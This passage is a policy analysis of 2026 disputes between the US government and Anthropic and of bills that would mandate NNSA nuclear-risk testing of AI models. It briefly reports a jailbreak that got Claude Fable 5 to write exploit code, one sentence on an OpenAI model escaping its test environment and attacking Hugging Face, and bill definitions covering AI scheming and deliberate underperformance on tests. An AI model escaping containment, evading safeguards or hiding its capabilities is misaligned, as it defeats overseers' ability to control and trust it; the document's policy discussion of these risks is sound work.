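A security agency also answers to an administration that buys from AI companies, regulates them and sometimes has disputes with them. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were renegotiating a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons.

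On 27 February, about an hour before a deadline the Pentagon had set, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. According to KIOS's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal power to impose so broad a ban, and that the label could only affect the use of Claude in military contracts. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

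The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Min (2026), in *US labels Anthropic a supply chain risk*, called the move unprecedented and said it could force other government contractors to stop using Claude. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, cites a Washington Post report that the dispute came to a head over a hypothetical attack in which the military might want Claude's help to shoot down an intercontinental missile. This question of what the government may do with Claude differs from the subject of the NNSA's tests, which concern what a malicious user might do with it, though both involved the same company and administration.

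After Anthropic went to court, Judge Rita Lin in California sided with it on 27 August against the broader federal restrictions, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

At least one of the government's testers lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model during a contract dispute. American intelligence agencies had been using the model to look for weaknesses in their own most secure systems. An official told the Associated Press that it had found some within hours, though it could not necessarily have exploited them in that time. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that the dispute had cut off parts of the NSA. Three weeks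 earlier, Trump had given that agency a leading role in assessing the most capable models. The lost access may not have affected the benchmark itself.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

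Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of it. The technique had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic added that the US government, the British AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. The company complied with the directive, but argued that the government should block a model only through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

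The government has published much less about its reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's cloud partner, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren reasoned that the government could lift a mistaken restraint but could not undo the harm of ignoring a correct warning. A defender of the order could make the same argument, though it supports a short halt better than one that lasts weeks.

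On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

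Lutnick's word "approve" is hard to reconcile with Trump's executive order, which disclaimed compulsory licensing ten days before the directive. But that disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models and does not limit the government's separate powers over exports. A developer can therefore take part in a voluntary review, hear nothing alarming, and still receive a compulsory order days after release. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

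Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign its own staff to help them, and provide computing power. These commitments should help the testers, but Anthropic made them as it was getting its products back, so it is hard to tell how free it was to refuse. A company in that position also has a reason not to dispute officials' findings in public.

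In the June case, at least, people outside the government could check part of its judgement. Anthropic tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all of them, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter arguing that the Mythos models were good at such work but "not uniquely good". They could base this on their own daily use of other models.

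Secrecy would rule out both checks for a nuclear finding. Anthropic could not compare the answer with other models' answers, and cleared experts could not dispute it in an open letter. The company would have to act on the word of a government that was also trying to keep it out of federal work. A favourable result raises a similar doubt when the two sides have just reconciled and want to stay on good terms. There is no evidence that the NNSA has ever adjusted a result for either reason, and its scientists have professional reasons not to, but an outsider would have no way to find out if it had.

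### Whether the disputes interrupted the NNSA's tests

Trump's February order applied to every agency and to "all use" of Anthropic's technology. Read literally, that includes a copy of Claude that NNSA keeps on a computer only for testing. In early March an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement is evidence of a review but not of a halt. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that federally funded laboratories did not know that week whether they could keep using Claude.

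The Pentagon's designation does not bind the NNSA directly, because the NNSA is part of DOE. It could have affected the contractors that run the weapons laboratories if they also work for the military and Hegseth's broad version had applied. On Anthropic's narrower reading, those contractors could have kept testing Claude for the NNSA. The August ruling in California favoured Anthropic on the wider federal restrictions, and in his memorandum of 5 June Trump suggested testing as a ground for exempting a company from a contract ban. The NNSA therefore probably had a legal way to have Claude tested by the autumn, though it may not have used it.

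The June directive was less of an obstacle because it covered only two models and barred only foreign nationals, and the NNSA's cleared testers are normally American citizens. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which would have stopped testers using its ordinary service but probably not those with a copy on a government machine. It is not public whether the NNSA had either model at the time.

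No dated public report shows that the NNSA stopped or paused its tests of Claude in 2026, and none shows that it continued them after February. Anthropic last described the work as current in that month's system card for Opus 4.6. Its June post on working with the government lists several White House offices, the Treasury and Commerce departments, and "relevant national security agencies", which may or may not include the NNSA. The lack of a nuclear section in its later system cards is weak evidence either way. Anthropic or the NNSA could settle the matter by publishing the date of the most recent test, which would not help anyone build a bomb.

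## Bills in Congress that would make testing for nuclear risk a duty

No law requires a developer to let the NNSA test its models, and since Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum, no published order requires the NNSA to test them. Two bills in Congress would change this, at least for large developers. The ATOMIC Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, deals only with nuclear risk. A Senate bill from 2025 covers almost any risk from an advanced model and would bar developers who don't cooperate from releasing their models.

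### The ATOMIC Act

Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) and Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California) introduced H.R. 9965, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), on 27 July 2026. According to the official U.S. House of Representatives record, the bill's purpose is to direct the NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to set up an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program". Two days after the bill was introduced, ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that the text was not yet available, so early coverage relied mostly on the sponsors' description.

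According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the national laboratories would test whether a model produces sensitive nuclear information, bypasses its own guardrails, deceives people or behaves unpredictably when the stakes are high. They would also help develop containment plans and technical standards. DOE would report to Congress within a year on its findings and whether more legislation was needed, then update the report annually until the seven-year programme ends. Developers would provide "secure access" and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets.

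The sponsors don't explain what secure access means. Testing with classified questions would require putting a copy of the model in a government environment, as in the Claude pilot, so a developer would have to trust the government with its model's weights even if the bill never mentions weights.

Accounts of which developers the bill covers also differ. Jacobs's office and KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* give one condition, at least $2 billion invested in AI development over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that a company would qualify if it had invested that much or used an enormous amount of computing power. It also reports that the bill defines advanced AI as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) "per second".

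The "per second" is almost certainly a mistake. No existing computer is nearly that fast, so the definition would cover nobody. The Senate bill uses the same number as a total for the training run, which a machine doing 10²⁰ operations a second would reach in about twelve days. Much of the ATOMIC Act appears to be taken from the Senate bill, including most of the programme's name and its seven-year term, so computing power probably determines which models count as advanced, and investment determines which of their developers have to take part. On that reading, a company that spent $1 billion on a model above the computing threshold would be exempt. If meeting either condition is enough, the company would have to submit to testing.

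### The five kinds of nuclear incident

The programme is built around the idea of an "AI nuclear incident". In the summary by Deseret News, the bill lists five kinds:

- a model gives information or help likely to serve the unlawful development, acquisition or use of a nuclear weapon or nuclear material;
- a model generates Restricted Data;
- someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities;
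- a foreign adversary or terrorist organization gains unauthorized access to such a system, or manipulates or interferes with it;
- a model engages in "scheming behavior" relating to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

Only the first is uplift in the usual sense. A model could generate Restricted Data without helping anyone, for example by working out a decades-old fact that physicists widely suspect but DOE has never released. A compulsory test would not make it easier for a cleared tester to tell the developer which answer caused the incident.

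Loss of control and foreign interference depend on how people connect AI to nuclear installations and how well they guard it, so testers would learn little about either by questioning a model. Scheming is easier to test for. The Senate bill defines it as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its capabilities. If the ATOMIC Act uses the same definition, deliberate underperformance on a nuclear test would count as an incident. That seems sensible, because testers can't rely on a reassuring result from a model that is hiding what it knows.

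The summary does not mention radiological weapons. "Nuclear material" might include radioactive sources, but American law generally treats those separately, as byproduct material. A programme that used the narrower definition would not cover dirty bombs, even though radiological weapons were the only kind for which Amazon's 2026 study found material uplift.

KDXU reports that companies "would be required" to provide access, but neither the sponsors' announcement nor the press coverage mentions a penalty for a developer that refuses. If the bill contains none, DOE would have little besides persuasion and publicity to enforce the requirement.

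The bill does not seem to have moved. In early August, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026*, listed one cosponsor and no action after the introduction. The House passed six nuclear energy bills in November, but H.R. 9965 is not among those listed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. Its absence is weak evidence of opposition, since the six bills concern nuclear power and H.R. 9965 went to the Science Committee. Time is a bigger problem, because bills that have not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 must start again, as the newsletter writer genathekernel (2026) notes in *Fuel, Financing, and Permits*.

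### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would give DOE 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data, weights, and details of its design and training. Unlike the ATOMIC Act, the bill has no clause on trade secrets, although other federal law restricts what officials may disclose.

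A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. The minimum is $365 million a year, which would ruin a start-up but might not deter one of the largest companies.

The bar on release is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the developer's cooperation, not on the test results. A developer that joined the programme and supplied everything DOE requested could release a model that had done alarmingly well on nuclear questions. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to wait for the results, although the Secretary might decide that "participate" means waiting. The bill also defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so a company could still use an untested model internally.

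The testing would be more ambitious than anything the NNSA is publicly known to have done with Claude. DOE would have to use jailbreaks that match or exceed those it expects in the real world, use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. Each participant would get a formal report that "clearly identifies" the risks found. However, the bill does not change the Atomic Energy Act, so a nuclear-risk report for a company without cleared staff would probably be limited to something like the "high-level metrics and guidance" that Anthropic receives.

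Within 360 days, DOE would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme could include nationalization among its options for handling a superintelligent AI, meaning one that matches or exceeds people in most tasks and might escape their control. The bill would end the programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it. According to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in early June 2026, more than eight months after its introduction.

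### Bills that rely on other departments

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft of 2 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, relies on the Commerce Department. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would give the department's CAISI a basis in law and have it certify private auditors. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and risk reports, then hire one of these auditors to check that they had met those duties. The draft mainly aims to protect against cyberattacks and fraud and to build a workforce that understands AI.

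Such an audit could reveal that a company had promised a nuclear test but never arranged one. It would be less useful for a company whose framework did not mention nuclear risk.

In July the two followed the draft with a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act*. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reports that the bill cuts the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and creates a public register of large frontier developers, who must disclose their owners. The register could help the NNSA, which needs to know who is training a model before it can ask for it.

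Several such bills came up in July, after an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that Congress was "struggling to keep up" (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order an emergency shutdown and would fine those who defy the order up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

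| Bill | Main agency | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC Act | NNSA | Those that invested $2 billion in five years | Give access for nuclear tests |
| S. 2938 | DOE | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations | Join tests for many risks; hand over code, data and weights on request |
| Great American AI Act draft | Commerce Department | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish frameworks and risk reports; hire a licensed auditor |
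| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Those earning $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million in computing to train | Keep the means to shut the model down; report incidents |

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to creating a power to stop a dangerous model, but it focuses on incidents and shutdown orders and would not set up a nuclear testing programme. The ATOMIC Act would set up the tests but, as far as its sponsors describe it, includes no power to act on the results.

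### What compulsion would add

Testing is voluntary, and Anthropic is the only developer publicly known to have had the NNSA red-team its models, though OpenAI repeatedly wrote that it needed DOE's help for a proper evaluation. Mandatory testing would let the NNSA ask every leading model the same questions and compare the answers.

Making testing a legal duty could also protect it from politics. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February, nobody outside the government could tell whether the NNSA had to stop testing Claude. A law requiring the agency to test the largest developers' models would have settled the question, because a president cannot cancel a statute the way he can cancel a memorandum. This seems a better argument for the ATOMIC Act than any its sponsors have made. Jacobs's warning about another Three Mile Island is much less persuasive, because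 Three Mile Island was a reactor accident unrelated to weapons or AI.

Maloy mainly argues that Congress needs facts before it regulates. She told Deseret News that people had asked her to get AI rules right and "not over-regulate it". Her military legislative assistant, Andrew Caprio, argued that Congress should protect testing and research so that it isn't forced to make decisions in response to a crisis. The AI Policy Network has endorsed the bill.

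The early coverage quotes no opponents, but several objections are foreseeable. Christopher Koopman has complained that developers can neither see nor contest the NSA's cyber benchmark. His complaint applies more strongly to a nuclear test that a company cannot refuse. The White House is another obstacle. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasts S. 2938 with Trump's move away from Biden's safety-centred approach, and Trump's cyber order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review.

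A company that gives access only because the law requires it may give testers less help. Companies that volunteer can provide engineers, model versions without refusal training, and advice on getting the best performance out of a model. A law can more easily require a company to hand over files than to cooperate willingly, and poor cooperation could make a model look less capable than it is.

The most serious practical difficulty may be the NNSA's capacity. If the five companies that Deseret News names as likely to be covered (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) each released four major models a year, and each test took the 30 days that Biden's memorandum allowed, the twenty tests would take 600 days of work a year. The NNSA would need at least two teams working without a break. The sponsors' announcement gives no budget. In late 2025 the agency was still asking for money because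 its computers could not support rapid evaluations. A legal duty without more staff and equipment could lead to long queues or superficial tests.

### One risk or many

The ATOMIC Act's narrow scope fits the reason for involving the government, which is the secrecy of weapon design. It also fits the NNSA's AI budget, which the U.S. Code section *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* restricts to nuclear security missions.

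The testing program in S. 2938 would have to be run from elsewhere in DOE, because the bill's "adverse AI incidents" include damage to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets", which weapons scientists have no special knowledge of. The bill also defines loss of control loosely, to include any system that acts contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one. The bill never mentions nuclear weapons. Its clause on weaponization by an adversary surely covers them, but a Secretary with limited time could run dozens of other tests before the nuclear ones.

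Developers would still prefer to hand over a model only once. If every department gets its own compulsory test, a company might have to install the same model in several secure environments and negotiate the terms each time. Congress could have the Commerce Department's CAISI, which already has agreements with the leading developers, collect the model and pass it to the NNSA for nuclear testing. Commerce could not replace the weapons laboratories as the tester, at least for nuclear risk.

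Neither department is neutral. Commerce promotes American industry, and it also sent the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June. DOE is a large AI customer. ExchangeMonitor notes that Maloy's bill came a week after the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the Genesis Mission, in which DOE and the NNSA take part. A department that needs the companies' best models for its research may not want to publish embarrassing findings about them.

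### Research or the power to stop a release

Jacobs, a backer of the ATOMIC Act, called its provisions "common-sense guardrails", but Caprio, another backer, told Deseret News that testing a model is "not putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss limits later. Caprio's description fits the published details better. Deseret News reports that testing would come before public deployment, but the sponsors' announcement includes no requirement that a developer wait for the results.

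If the NNSA found serious uplift under a research-only law, the Attorney General could still seek an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, or the Commerce Department could issue another order like the one on Fable 5. But officials would be improvising, and the developer would not know in advance how the government would respond to a given finding.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes settling some of this beforehand. Developers would have to notify the government of a serious incident within 24 hours. An agency would then coordinate emergency containment if appropriate and investigate the cause, with legal authority to examine the model. Congress could attach these duties to the ATOMIC Act's existing definition of a nuclear incident, although a definition that counts every appearance of Restricted Data would cause some needless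 emergencies.

With a full veto, the NNSA could stop a product based on evidence that the company was not allowed to see, and a mistaken finding could stay in force for months. A court might also treat a ban on publishing weights as a prior restraint on speech, the problem Judge Warren faced in the case against *The Progressive*. Congress could reduce these risks by limiting any halt to a few weeks unless a judge with access to the classified evidence extended it.

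Research alone may be enough at first for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but a warning that comes after an open-weight model is released is too late. Congress could therefore require developers to wait for a nuclear-risk test only when they plan to publish a model's weights. This rule would affect fewer releases than a general licence and would cover the ones that nobody can reverse.

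### Open-weight and foreign models

None of these bills can recall weights that are already on the internet. S. 2938 counts an open-source release as deployment, but its prohibition applies to new releases. It also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced model for use in commerce, so a hobbyist who removed the refusals from a large open-weight model and posted the result might owe $1 million a day. A terrorist who modified the model in secret would be unlikely to register with DOE first.

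The computing threshold leaves another gap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text. A model with 40 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4 percent of the threshold. As developers learn to train with fewer operations, more capable models will fall below it. Under S. 2938 the Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The ATOMIC Act's $2 billion condition has a similar weakness, since a frugal company could stay under it for years.

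Foreign developers are even harder to reach. S. 2938 applies to models meant for "interstate or foreign commerce", so on paper a Chinese company with American customers would have to give DOE its weights on request. The company would more likely stop serving those customers, and if it had already published the weights, people in the United States and elsewhere could still download them.

When Deseret News asked about less well-known companies, Caprio cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which he said had distilled its model from American ones by asking them millions of questions. He said DeepSeek's model "doesn't actually process". In his view, testing the largest developers would in effect test the smaller ones too, because many smaller developers train on output from the largest developers' models.

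He is right that the leading models are a useful guide to the rest. If the strongest models cannot help with a weapon even with their refusals removed, a weaker model probably can't either, whether or not its developer copied anything. But this inference holds only while the tested companies stay ahead, and only for abilities that improve with general skill.

The rest of the reply is much weaker. A distilled model can answer questions that nobody put to the model it learned from. An American model that refuses questions about weapons will also pass on few answers about them, so most of the copy's information on the subject will come from web pages and technical documents that its own developer collected. That developer can add more documents, combine answers from several American models, or train the copy further on physics problems. The copy might then contain information that none of the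 tested models has.

Testing the original model would not make even a perfect copy safer. If the NNSA found a fault in Claude, Anthropic could block the dangerous questions with a classifier on its own servers, but a copy that a competitor built from Claude's answers would not have that classifier. The test would at best warn the government what to expect from the copy, and the warning might come late. If a foreign developer needed nine months to catch up, a fault that the NNSA found in the programme's first month could be in a freely available model before Congress received its first yearly report.

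The NNSA could address part of this gap by testing open-weight models, which it can do without the developer's consent. Biden's memorandum included these models in the agency's task, but the public accounts of the ATOMIC Act do not mention them. A clause could require the laboratories to test the most capable ones each year, regardless of who made them or what they cost. This would not require Beijing's cooperation or new power over American companies. The NNSA could not withdraw a model that failed, but it could warn those who guard plutonium and enriched uranium that more people now knew how to use these materials.
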